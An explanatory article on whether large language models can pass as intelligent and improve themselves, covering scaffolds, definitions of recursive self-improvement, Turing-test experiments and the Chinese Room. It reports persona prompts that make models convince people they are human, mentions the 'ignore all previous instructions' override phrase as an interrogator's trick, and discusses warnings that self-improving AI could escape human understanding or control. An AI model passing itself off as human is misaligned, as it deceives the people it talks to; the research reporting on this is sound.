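# Can large language models pass as intelligent and improve themselves beyond human understanding?

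## What exactly is being claimed?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that its developers train to predict the next piece of a text. They usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs.

People often make two claims about large language models together. The first is that a model with enough text to draw on and good engineering around it can behave so much like an intelligent person that nobody can tell the difference. The second is that such a system could go on to improve itself in ways that people cannot follow. Eric Schmidt, who led Google from 2001 to 2011, combined both claims in an interview, Noema's *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*. He listed an "infinite context window", agents that reason in steps, and the ability to turn a written request into a working program. He expected that such agents would at some point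 start to work together, and some people believe that they would develop a language of their own: "And that's the point when we won't understand what the models are doing."

That is a long way to travel in a few sentences, and checking the steps takes some vocabulary.

### How a model writes

An LLM reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model turns each number into a vector, a long list of numbers that encodes what the token might mean, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a token's vector picks up information from the tokens before it. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment,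 and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. The last step produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the computation again on the longer text. A page of writing takes several hundred repetitions.

The model's weights are the numbers that determine what each layer does to the vectors. A large model has billions of them, and they are set automatically during training. A program compares the model's prediction for the next token with the token that actually follows, then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Later rounds of training use examples of good answers to instructions, human ratings of the model's output, and problems that the model learns to work through in writing before it answers.

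Producing an answer doesn't change the model's weights. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes the process as a function, f(p) → a, in which the model f takes a prompt p, returns an answer a and retains nothing. A chatbot seems to remember the conversation because the software around it puts the earlier exchange back into every new prompt. When a user corrects a mistake, the model's weights normally stay the same. An exception is test-time training, in which a system updates its weights while in use. Chen, Wang and Qu's (2026) survey of 1,250 papers, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, counts this among the ways a system can improve after release.

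Everything specific to the task has to fit into the context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time. Developers measure the window in tokens and have made it much longer, but "infinite" windows are not literally infinite. In the standard design, the amount of computation grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the computation.

### From a model to an agent

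Engineers work around these limits with a scaffold, the software that surrounds a model, which many papers call a harness. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, lists typical parts: the standing instructions that precede every request, the code that passes the model's output to tools, and the code that extracts a final answer. Some scaffolds also include stored notes, repeated attempts and rules for when to stop. An agent is a model in a scaffold that carries out a task over many steps, rather than a model called only once.

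Suppose someone asks, "Which invoices in my March folder are still unpaid, and what do they come to?" A bare model receives only that sentence. The best answer it can give is that it can't see the folder, but it may instead make up a plausible list of invoices.

When a person gives an agent the same sentence, the scaffold first puts more text in front of it, including descriptions of the available tools, such as one that lists files and one that runs programs. The model first outputs a line requesting the list of files. The scaffold recognises the line as a tool request, fetches the list and pastes it into the context. The model then writes a short program to read each file and add up the unpaid amounts. The scaffold runs the program and pastes back an error message, because two of the invoices are scans. The model writes a second version. After six or seven rounds it writes an answer with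 a total, and the loop ends. The weights never change during this process, so if the same person asks about April a month later, the agent will run into the same error with scanned invoices unless the scaffold saved a note about them.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly distinguishes an AI model, which it describes as the engine, from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components. Loose claims about what "AI" can do confuse the two. In the example, the system could find the invoices, but the model alone could not have. The distinction matters even more when people talk about an AI that improves "itself", because the improvement may be in the weights, the scaffold, or a successor that shares neither. The scaffold is the easiest of these to change because it consists of ordinary text and code, which an agent can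 read and edit like any other file.

### Five links

The popular claim is a chain of five:

1. Nobody can tell the system's output from a person's.
2. A system whose output nobody can tell from an intelligent person's is itself intelligent.
3. More context and better engineering around the model are enough to get there.
4. Such a system can improve itself.
5. Its improvements outrun what observers can follow.

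Each of these claims can be true while the next is false, so people should not accept or reject them all together, though they tend to.

In Turing's 1950 test, a judge must tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. Passing shows that a model's text can convince judges that it is a person. Whether the model is intelligent depends on what intelligence is, so a sceptic can accept the result and still deny that the model is intelligent. David Leslie, whom Keller and Eisenmann quote and disagree with, says that LLMs "stitch together vectorized symbol strings based on the probabilities of their co-occurrence" and lack the basic capacities for meaning. Better text would not persuade anyone who holds this view, because they object to how the text is produced.

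One can also accept that a perfect imitation of intelligence would be intelligence, and still doubt that longer context windows and better scaffolds will produce one. One reason is that the progress may come from training, which changes the model's weights. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, attributes much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics to a form of training in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards the kind of text that led to correct ones. If Salvaggio is right, models could come to imitate intelligence perfectly, and the claim about context and engineering would still be wrong, or at least badly incomplete.

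A deeper doubt is whether LLMs are the right approach at all. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science, describes this doubt without endorsing it. He says some people regard LLMs as matchers of past patterns, poorly suited to the conceptual leaps that real improvement requires. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, concedes that the judgment of a great researcher might not come from more computing power and data. Progress would then need a new idea, such as a different architecture, though Anthropic thinks this unlikely. Unlike Leslie's objection, these doubts are predictions about what models will fail to do, so results can refute them.

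Even a system that passes for an intelligent person, and is in fact intelligent, would not necessarily be able to build a better LLM, because most intelligent people cannot. The few who can do it work in large teams with a lot of hardware. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, makes a similar argument in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* (2026). He calls the idea that AIs will start to generate better and better AIs by themselves "nonsense", because a system would also have to enhance its own training and hardware and test the results exhaustively in the real world. Salvaggio objects that models' progress on tasks with answers that a program can check does not show that they have improved at the other things needed to build a successor.

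A system can also improve itself without passing as intelligent. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, played itself millions of times without any data from human games, and came to beat earlier versions that had defeated the best human players. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* uses it as an example of self-improvement in a narrow domain. AlphaGo Zero could not hold a conversation. Showing that LLMs are not intelligent therefore does not by itself show that they cannot take part in their own improvement.

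Finally, a system may improve itself while people follow every step. Chen and colleagues call one such case bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed external measure, such as a set of tests that its code must pass. People can read the score after each round. The worry behind the last link is about faster improvement that is less tied to such a measure. In 2026 a group that included chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a statement warning of "a real risk" that capabilities accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Jack Clark of Anthropic has reprinted it in full. Zittrain cautions in the Harvard Gazette that if superintelligence is defined as what humans cannot keep up with, the conclusion is already in the premise, and it remains an open question whether computers could reach dimensions of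 intelligence that people could not fathom.

### Two senses of "understanding"

Leslie and the signatories of that statement both talk about a lack of understanding, but Leslie means that the model does not understand what it writes about, while the signatories mean that people might not understand the model.

System understanding, meaning the model's grasp of a subject, has no agreed definition. Keller and Eisenmann cite a framework by Huili Chen and others that sorts the existing accounts. On ability-based accounts, a machine understands a subject if it behaves well enough and succeeds on tests. On model-based accounts, it also needs suitable internal representations of the world. A machine can meet the first standard but not the second, so two people who agree on every observation may still disagree about whether it understands.

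Whether humans understand an LLM depends on what engineers and scientists know about it. They know the hardware, can write down every multiplication that turns input into output, and chose the training objective. But they mostly do not know what procedure the model's billions of automatically tuned weights carry out when it solves a problem, and they cannot reliably predict its abilities from its design, data and objective. Researchers call this the black-box problem.

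Either kind of understanding can exist without the other. A pocket calculator understands nothing, but its makers know exactly how it works. A colleague understands the accounts, though no neuroscientist can trace how. So even if an LLM doesn't really understand anything, people may be unable to follow what it does, because a process without a mind can still be too complicated to follow. Nor is people's inability to explain how an LLM works evidence that it has a mind. People also failed to understand much of what goes on inside LLMs well before any LLM could plausibly improve itself, so this problem does not depend on self-improvement, though self-improvement might make it worse.

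### What counts as recursive self-improvement

The claim that a system can improve itself causes the most confusion, because people use one term, recursive self-improvement (RSI), for several things. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes the core idea as an AI system designing and creating a better one, which creates an even better one, and so on. The idea comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". People disagree about how much of the work the AI has to do alone for the term to apply.

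Some leading companies count any contribution by AI to improving models as recursive self-improvement (RSI), while others count only a fully autonomous process, the Associated Press reported in September 2026 in a story carried by Mint. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the agency that RSI in the looser sense has gone on for years, because researchers use one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthropic uses the strict sense, a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds, "We are not there yet." The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025) reports a third definition from Schmidt, who told an audience that RSI is "when it's learning on its own", which was not yet true.

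OpenAI has used the term both ways. According to the newsletter article *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026), the company wrote in mid-2026 that it saw "early signs" of RSI in today's systems. A few months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described "progress toward RSI" and said the company did not yet know how to reach "full RSI" safely. It also reported that people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

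The most useful distinction is between weak and strong recursion, which Dean Ball draws in *Iron Makes Iron* (Hyperdimensional, 2026). Ball works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself, as when smiths used iron tools to make more iron and railways carried the rails for further railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own, which as far as anyone knows has never happened. Ball sees ample evidence of weak recursion at the AI companies and almost none of strong recursion. For AI, weak recursive self-improvement (RSI) means that people direct the work and models speed it up, while full RSI means that an AI system builds a better successor without human help and the successor does the same.

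Ball thinks that weak RSI could bring faster gains over the next year or so than any yet seen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, argues that the defining feature is feedback, meaning that the improvements from one cycle have to add to the capacity for further improvement. Greater participation by AI, such as writing a large share of the code, does not by itself demonstrate this feedback. The same analysis notes that the loop can run through a combination of agents, people, automatic tests and computers, and need not consist of one program rewriting its own code.

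Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, would not call such an arrangement RSI. When the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed the idea in 2008, Lermen recalls, it meant a system that rewrites the algorithm it thinks with, which would require it to understand its own workings. Today's models have no special insight into theirs. An AI studying an LLM faces the same black box as a human researcher, and would mostly adjust data and training settings and see what scores better. By this narrow definition, a company could automate its entire research staff and still not have RSI. But the automated staff would have trouble keeping each new generation true to the goals of the last, and Lermen expects people to lose control in the end with or without RSI.

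## Can people tell a language model from a person?

Researchers can directly test whether people can tell an LLM from a person. They usually use a game that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, and LLMs have recently begun to win it.

### Turing's game

In the original version of the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which one is the woman, while the man pretends to be her. Turing suggested replacing the man with a machine and asking whether the interrogator would misidentify the woman as often as with the man.

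Most researchers now use a simpler version of the game. An interrogator chats by text with two witnesses at once, knowing that one is a person and the other a machine. Both witnesses try to convince the interrogator that they are the human, and the interrogator then has to choose between them. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picks it as the human. Interrogators who can't tell the witnesses apart will pick the machine about half the time, so a win rate that isn't significantly below 50% counts as a pass.

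Some researchers set a much lower bar and say that a machine passes if it fools 30% of its judges. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out that this number comes from a separate prediction. Turing was forecasting progress, not setting a pass mark, when he wrote that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making a correct identification after five minutes.

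### Jones and Bergen's experiments

The fullest evidence comes from a study by two cognitive scientists, Jones and Bergen. They released it as a preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), and published it in the journal PNAS in May 2026 as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, adding an experiment with longer chats. Earlier tests had often used a single chat, after which the interrogator said whether the partner was human. A machine can pass that test more easily, because the interrogator has no person to compare it with and doesn't know how many of the partners are machines. In one such test, people judged the LLM GPT-4o to be human 77% of the time. When other researchers tested older LLMs in the three-party format, where the interrogator compares a machine with a person, interrogators correctly identified the LLMs more than 90% of the time.

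Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses in advance and ran the three-party game with two groups, 126 undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The screen looked like a messaging app split into two chats, and no message could exceed 300 characters. After five minutes at most, the interrogator judged which chat was with the human and gave a reason. This produced 1,023 usable games. The median game had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes.

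The machine witnesses were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows hand-written rules. ELIZA was included as a check, because if interrogators could not identify even ELIZA as a machine, the game would not have been a valid test. Software delayed each machine's replies according to the length of the messages, since instant answers would have revealed that it was a machine.

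The LLMs played under two kinds of prompt. In the minimal prompt, Jones and Bergen told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. They also gave it the rules, some recent news and facts that the human participants would know, such as what the study paid. The persona prompt added a character to play, a young and rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this prompt after trying five prompts on seven LLMs, then tested it in new games in the main studies.

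| Machine witness | Win rate, undergraduates | Win rate, Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% (74 of 107) | 76% (111 of 147) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% (49 of 108) | 65% (90 of 139) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal prompt | 26% (14 of 53) | 47% (33 of 70) |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% (18 of 65) | 42% (32 of 76) |
| ELIZA | 18% (11 of 60) | 27% (20 of 73) |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% (9 of 54) | 25% (18 of 71) |

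Over both groups, GPT-4.5 with the persona won 73% of its games and LLaMa won 56%. ELIZA won only 23%, so interrogators could usually spot a weak machine. The evidence for a pass is stronger for GPT-4.5 than for LLaMa, because interrogators in both groups picked GPT-4.5 over a real person significantly more often than chance. LLaMa's 45% among undergraduates counts as a pass only because, over 108 games, it was not significantly different from 50%. Those games are also consistent with a true win rate as low as about 36%.

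Without the persona, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and LLaMa to 38%. GPT-4.5 with the minimal prompt did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. One could object that the person who wrote the persona prompt did the imitating. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instructions, and that further training could build the same behaviour into the model. But they accept that the gap matters, because the minimal prompt already told the model its goal. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said the models can appear humanlike but are less able to work out what that takes.

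### Which questions exposed the machine

Interrogators made small talk about the witness's day or job in 61% of games, and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in half. Only 12% of games included the tests of knowledge and reasoning that Turing had in mind, such as chess or mathematics.

Small talk was a poor way to identify a machine, and questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective. A model's training text contains many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind, which makes this less surprising. Interrogators were right most often when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a known trick for derailing LLMs, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few interrogators tried either approach, and those who did may already have been better at telling machines from people.

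Interrogators tended to be right when they judged a witness to be human because the witness did not know something an AI would know. An LLM in this game therefore has to hide most of what it could say. Bergen also told the university that the models won by making humanlike mistakes, and that displaying knowledge would not have helped them.

Interrogators who knew about LLMs or often used chatbots were not consistently more accurate. The undergraduates did better than the Prolific participants, perhaps because they could ask fellow students about campus life, though they were also more accurate with almost every other kind of question. Even so, they picked GPT-4.5 as the human over their fellow students in more than two thirds of games.

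### Fifteen minutes instead of five

For the longer experiment, Jones and Bergen recruited 205 people through Prolific and made every chat last the full 15 minutes. The 396 games had a median of 22 messages each. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used its successor, GPT-5, with the same persona prompt. GPT-5 won 59% of its games (89 of 150), LLaMa 56% (84 of 151) and ELIZA 17% (16 of 95).

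Both LLMs passed again in the fifteen-minute game, though the extra ten minutes may have helped the interrogators a little. GPT-5's 59% is well below GPT-4.5's 76% among Prolific participants in the five-minute game, but the model changed along with the time limit. LLaMa is the better comparison because the model and the source of participants stayed the same. It went from 65% to 56%, a drop that samples of this size could easily produce by chance. In the five-minute studies, interrogators facing LLaMa also did somewhat better in games that ran longer.

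Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. If its messages had been indistinguishable from a person's, they would have picked it half the time, so they must have noticed some difference and mistaken it for a sign of being human. Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of what people and machines are like, and a model can fit their idea of a person better than a real person does. Some people would also be picked more often than others, and the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play a slangy 19-year-old. A win rate therefore measures interrogators' judgments and can't show whether a machine's text is like human text.

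### A difference in the text that people miss

Judges may fail to tell a language model from a person because the text contains no difference to find, in which case no judge could do better than chance, or because they overlook a difference that is there. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases in *Beyond pass or fail*, a study with 3,824 human interrogators.

Zhao and colleagues used written answers instead of live chat. People and GPT models answered questions about short stories in which characters lie, joke or misunderstand each other. Nobody had told the models to sound human. The researchers kept only correct answers, so that nobody could spot the machine by its mistakes. They paired 120 answers from GPT-5 with 120 from people, and 119 from the older GPT-4 with 119 from people. Each interrogator read one story with one pair of answers and made a single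 judgment. Half the interrogators had to pick the human's answer and half the AI's.

To test whether the AI's answers differed from people's, the researchers measured 12 crude features of each answer, including length, typing errors, punctuation and repetition. They then fitted a simple statistical classifier that used these features to guess which answer in each pair came from the AI. It was right for about 98% of the GPT-4 pairs and 92% of the GPT-5 pairs. GPT-5 wrote more like people than GPT-4 did, but its answers were still easy to distinguish from theirs.

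For the judges, Zhao and colleagues report a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"), which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a habit of favouring one response. Suppose a judge has to say whether the AI's answer came first or second. A hit is saying "first" when it did come first, and a false alarm is saying "first" when it came second. A judge who always says "first" scores 100% on hits but also 100% on false alarms, and so has shown no ability at all. The formula is

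d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, with 50% at zero. Take a judge who is right 65% of the time and has no leaning towards either position. The hit rate is 65% and the false-alarm rate 35%, which z turns into 0.385 and −0.385, so d′ is 0.77. Pure guessing gives a d′ of zero.

Many researchers divide this difference by the square root of two when a judge chooses between two items. Zhao and colleagues do not, so their d′ of 0.77 corresponds to an accuracy of 65% rather than 71%. Their formula gives roughly the following accuracies.

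| Judge and material | Asked to pick the AI's answer | Asked to pick the human's answer |
|---|---|---|
| People judging GPT-4 answers | d′ 1.36 (about 75% right) | d′ 1.10 (about 71%) |
| People judging GPT-5 answers | d′ 0.77 (about 65%) | d′ 0.27 (about 55%) |
| GPT-5 judging GPT-5 answers | d′ 2.09 (about 85%) | d′ 2.01 (about 84%) |

The percentages are approximate. The researchers calculated d′ for each pair of answers from only a few judgments, then averaged the results. Their correction for perfect scores caps d′ at about 2.56 for any single pair. The cap lowers the average most for the best judge, GPT-5, which was probably right more often than the table shows.

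People did close to chance when they had to pick out the human's answer, while a simple classifier got more than nine in ten right from the same text. The comparison is slightly unfair to people, because the classifier learned from labelled examples and each person got one try without feedback. But people also mistakenly treated long answers as a sign of AI, which had worked for GPT-4 but no longer worked for GPT-5. Dense punctuation and a lack of typing errors had become the useful signs. People who often used chatbots were better at picking up on these, at least when asked to find the AI.

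GPT-5 used the right signs but described poorly how it used them. When asked to explain its choices, it named many of the features they depended on, but got the direction of some wrong. It said it treated detail, readability and an analytical tone as marks of AI, when its choices treated them as marks of a person. On a scale where 1 means that the stated and actual weights match perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated, it scored about 0.30, well below the human judges. The actual weights are statistical estimates, so features that occur together could explain some of the mismatch.

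A model that nobody asked to sound human may be easy to detect. The best evidence on models that were trying to pass comes from *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026), which gave automatic judges 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's games. The original interrogators had judged 55% of these pairs correctly, while Claude Opus 4.6 judged 78% correctly and GPT-5.5 76%. GPTZero, a commercial detector that estimates how likely an LLM would be to produce a given text, reached 89% using only the witnesses' messages.

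The persona prompt fooled the LLM judges much as it had fooled people. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from 96% on witnesses without a persona to 59% on those with one, and the human interrogators' accuracy fell from 69% to 40%. GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed. However, GPTZero was right in only 59% of the games with ELIZA, which both LLM judges spotted every time, presumably because ELIZA's stock phrases don't look like LLM output. Hager and colleagues caution that the best judges were newer than the models they judged and may have been trained on text from those models. With that caveat, the chats that passed for human in 2025 did differ detectably from human ones, but the interrogators missed or misread the difference.

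### Finnish, speech and groups

Jones and Bergen's participants chatted in English with partners much like themselves, the setting where a model has the most training text. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected an LLM to do worse in Finnish, because there is much less Finnish text to train on and everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. They registered a prediction that judges would beat chance, but it failed. In 36 games with ChatGPT 5.2, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times and wrong 16 times, with three undecided.

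The researchers also gave the model less help. They showed ChatGPT the description of the experiment that the human players had received and had it write its own prompt, rather than writing a persona for it. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. This weakens Bergen's remark that models have trouble working out how to seem human, or at least suggests that a newer model has less trouble when asked to plan its performance first.

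The judges' most common clue was language, especially colloquial Finnish. Half of them started with it, and judgments based on it were wrong more often than right. Questions aimed at the known quirks of LLMs seemed to work better. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, far longer than Jones and Bergen's, but may not have been much more demanding, because a typical judge asked only about five questions. With only 33 decided games, judges who would be right two thirds of the time in the long run could have produced this result by bad luck.

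Segersven had earlier tried a similar game with rock climbers, in which the LLM was less successful. It got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

Speech has been much harder to fake than text. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded conversations of 20 to 60 seconds between volunteers and nine speech-to-speech systems. In 2,968 judgments, 397 listeners decided whether the second speaker was human. They took the machine for a person between 7% and 31% of the time, depending on the system. They recognised real people as human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

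The content of the machines' speech was mostly fine. They followed the conversation, and raters scored their logic and memory close to human level. Their manner gave them away, and so did their voices, which had a regular rhythm, misplaced stress, and no "um" or audible breath. Raters listened to recordings, with no real person alongside for comparison, and the systems date from 2025. The test shows that passing in text did not carry over to speech at that point, but the gap may have narrowed since.

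There is little evidence on groups. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put people and LLM agents in chat rooms of four for three minutes, then had everyone name the humans. The 17 human participants were 72% accurate, but the researchers describe their scoring inconsistently, so it is unclear how accurate random guessing would have been. They also used only small, freely available models, which wrote messages three times as long as people's and sent far more of them. Better models with better prompts would be unlikely to stand out in these ways.

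In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) had 203 people read real Reddit threads next to threads that an LLM had written on the same post. Across 1,205 judgments, the readers identified the real thread 61% of the time. They were right 66% of the time when GPT-4o had written the other thread and 56% when Llama 3 70B had. Longer threads were not clearly easier to judge. Bouleimen and colleagues count the 39% error rate as more than enough for a pass, using a 30% threshold taken from Turing's forecast. But the readers still did better than the 50% expected from guessing, though not by much.

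### Imitating someone the judge knows

All these machines only had to pass as a person, but Wellyanto and colleagues built one to pass as a particular man, the paper's lead author, in front of his friends. The system drew on about 434,000 messages from ten years of chats, a personality test, notes on his writing style and a short autobiography. For every reply, software found the 50 most relevant excerpts from his old chats and added them to the prompt for Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model.

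Twenty friends played without knowing that an AI was involved. In 10 games, the system competed against a friend who was also pretending to be the author, and the interrogator took the system for the real author 7 times. In 20 games, it competed against the author himself, and the interrogators chose correctly 13 times. When all the players were people, interrogators had found the right person in 17 of 30 games. None of these results differs significantly from chance. When the researchers asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, 6 of the 20 friends said they had suspected it.

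The rules made the machine harder to catch, because players had to discuss a set problem, such as getting a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and could not ask what they had given each other for their last birthday. The friends who did catch it mostly noticed exaggeration, such as too many emojis and repeated use of "Yo bruh". It also let an insult pass that the person it was imitating would have answered. Another group, cited by Wellyanto and colleagues, asked people to rank possible replies by how likely a given person was to have written them, and found that imitations that did well with strangers failed with acquaintances.

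### Are the tests too easy?

*The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) criticizes Jones and Bergen's five-minute studies in detail. The chats had only about eight messages. Participants alternated between interrogator and witness, which may have confused them. Nobody checked that they had understood the instructions or paid them more for correct answers. Interrogators got worse over the rounds, when practice should have made them better, and nearly a quarter of them judged ELIZA to be human.

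Rahimov and colleagues compared two tests of their own. In the simple one, people had a single two-minute chat. In the stricter one, they passed a quiz on the rules and then chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI side by side, and both humans earned a bonus if the interrogator chose correctly. An off-the-shelf LLM passed the simple test but failed the strict one. The strict test changed several things at once, so we can't tell which made the difference. But it lasted no longer than Jones and Bergen's games, so motivation and clear roles may matter more than length. Rahimov and colleagues also cite earlier tests in which interrogators identified GPT-4 Turbo in 97% of cases with no time limit, and ChatGPT-4 in nine games out of ten in chats of about seven minutes. However, those tests used older models and different prompts.

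ELIZA's win rate of 23% is the most damaging detail, because it suggests that many interrogators were guessing. If they all either saw through ELIZA or guessed at random, almost half of them were guessing. Some did have a reason for picking ELIZA, as they didn't expect an AI to be rude. Guessing pulls every result towards 50%, so it could explain a good part of LLaMa's 56%. It can't explain GPT-4.5's 73%, because interrogators who aren't paying attention have no reason to prefer the machine and so wouldn't push its win rate above 50%. Rahimov and colleagues think that any result above 50% is a sign of a badly run experiment. That would follow if all people seemed equally human in a chat, but people differ in how human they seem.

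The 15-minute games partly address the complaint about length, and ELIZA did worse in them, but they don't address the complaint about judges. Jones and Bergen found no advantage for people who knew more about LLMs, but they did not recruit experts, pay for correct answers or let anyone practise with feedback, all of which they list as future work. Other results suggest that such judges would do better. In Zhao and colleagues' study, frequent chatbot users were better at finding the AI, and in the speech test the people most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time, against 64% for the least familiar.

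### Indistinguishable to whom?

The experiments suggest that most people, chatting by text with a stranger for up to 15 minutes, can't reliably identify an LLM that has been given a good description of the person it should play. The result depends on these conditions. GPT-4.5 won about twice as often with a persona as without one, and the speech systems of 2025 failed within a minute. GPTZero could distinguish LLMs from people, as could GPT-5 when it judged its own answers.

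These limits are less reassuring in daily life than in a laboratory. Interrogators in Turing's game know that one of their two partners is a machine and are looking for it. Someone answering a message from a stranger usually has no such warning, no second chat for comparison and no detector running.

The popular claim was also about imitating an *intelligent* person, but the winning persona was a shy teenager who did well partly by not knowing things. An interrogator who spent a week working with the witness on a hard problem would be testing a different ability. Whether even a perfect imitation would amount to intelligence is a separate question, which people disputed long before any machine could win the game.

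## Does passing as intelligent show intelligence?

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be human more often than they judged real people to be human. Philosophers had argued for decades about what such a result would prove, but they were often addressing different questions. One is whether the machine is intelligent, meaning that it can solve a wide range of problems well. Another is whether its words mean anything to it, so that "hamburger" is about hamburgers and isn't just a shape that tends to follow certain other shapes. A third is whether the machine is conscious, meaning that it feels like something to be it. An argument about one of these questions may not bear on the others.

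### Turing's case for judging by behaviour

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion and proposed replacing it with his game. He defended the game against the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing answered that by this standard nobody could know that another person thinks, since the only way to be sure would be to be that person. Instead, he wrote, people usually rely on the "polite convention that everyone thinks".

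Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. We can't observe other people's thinking, so we credit them with it because of what they say and do.
2. It would be unfair to demand more of a machine.
3. So a machine that converses as well as a thinking person deserves the same credit.

Turing imagined a demanding conversation, like an oral exam that shows whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks a sonnet-writing machine whether "a spring day" would have done as well as "a summer's day", and it replies that the line wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. Few of Jones and Bergen's interrogators questioned anyone this way, so their results are weaker evidence than the argument requires, although current LLMs would have no trouble with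 questions about sonnets.

Turing thought passing his test was enough for a machine to count as thinking, but not necessary. A machine might think in a very different way from a person and lose the game for that reason. He agreed that consciousness was mysterious, but didn't believe that anyone had to solve the mystery before answering his question.

The first premise is the weak point, because we have other evidence besides behaviour. The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes this objection in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* (2026). We know that other people have brains like ours, and that affects what we can conclude from their behaviour. Maudlin compares this to judging whether a piece of fruit was grown. A glance is enough in a grocery store, but not if you know that many people have been making imitation fruit. Developers train LLMs to produce humanlike text,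 so such text is weaker evidence of thought when it comes from an LLM than when it comes from a stranger. This is a reason to ask for more evidence, but it doesn't show that the LLM isn't thinking.

### Searle's Chinese Room

The best-known argument against judging by behaviour comes from the philosopher John Searle. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book in English, knowing no Chinese. People outside pass in sheets of Chinese writing, and the rules tell him which Chinese symbols to pass back, based only on their shapes. Unknown to him, the sheets contain stories and questions about them, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant because his hamburger was burnt ate it. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he still doesn't understand Chinese.

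1. A computer running a program only handles symbols by their shape, according to rules.
2. The man in the room does all of this and understands no Chinese.
3. So running a program is not enough for understanding, however good the answers are.

Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded people as machines that think. He believed that understanding comes from the brain's physical and chemical powers, and that another material with the same powers would also produce it. But the same program can run on almost anything, including a man with a rule book, so he concluded that understanding can't come from the program.

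The most common answer is the systems reply, which holds that the man is only one component and that the whole system of man, rules and scratch paper understands Chinese. Searle responds by having the man memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system is now inside him and he still doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle concludes that no part of him can understand it either.

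That last step doesn't follow, because a part can have an ability that the whole lacks. A hotel doesn't speak French just because one of its guests does. Searle's better response is to ask why anyone would believe there is a second understander inside the man. The only reason given is that the answers are good, but the two sides disagree about whether good answers are enough to show understanding. He adds that if processing information were enough, his stomach would understand things too. So neither the room argument nor the systems reply settles whether the system understands anything.

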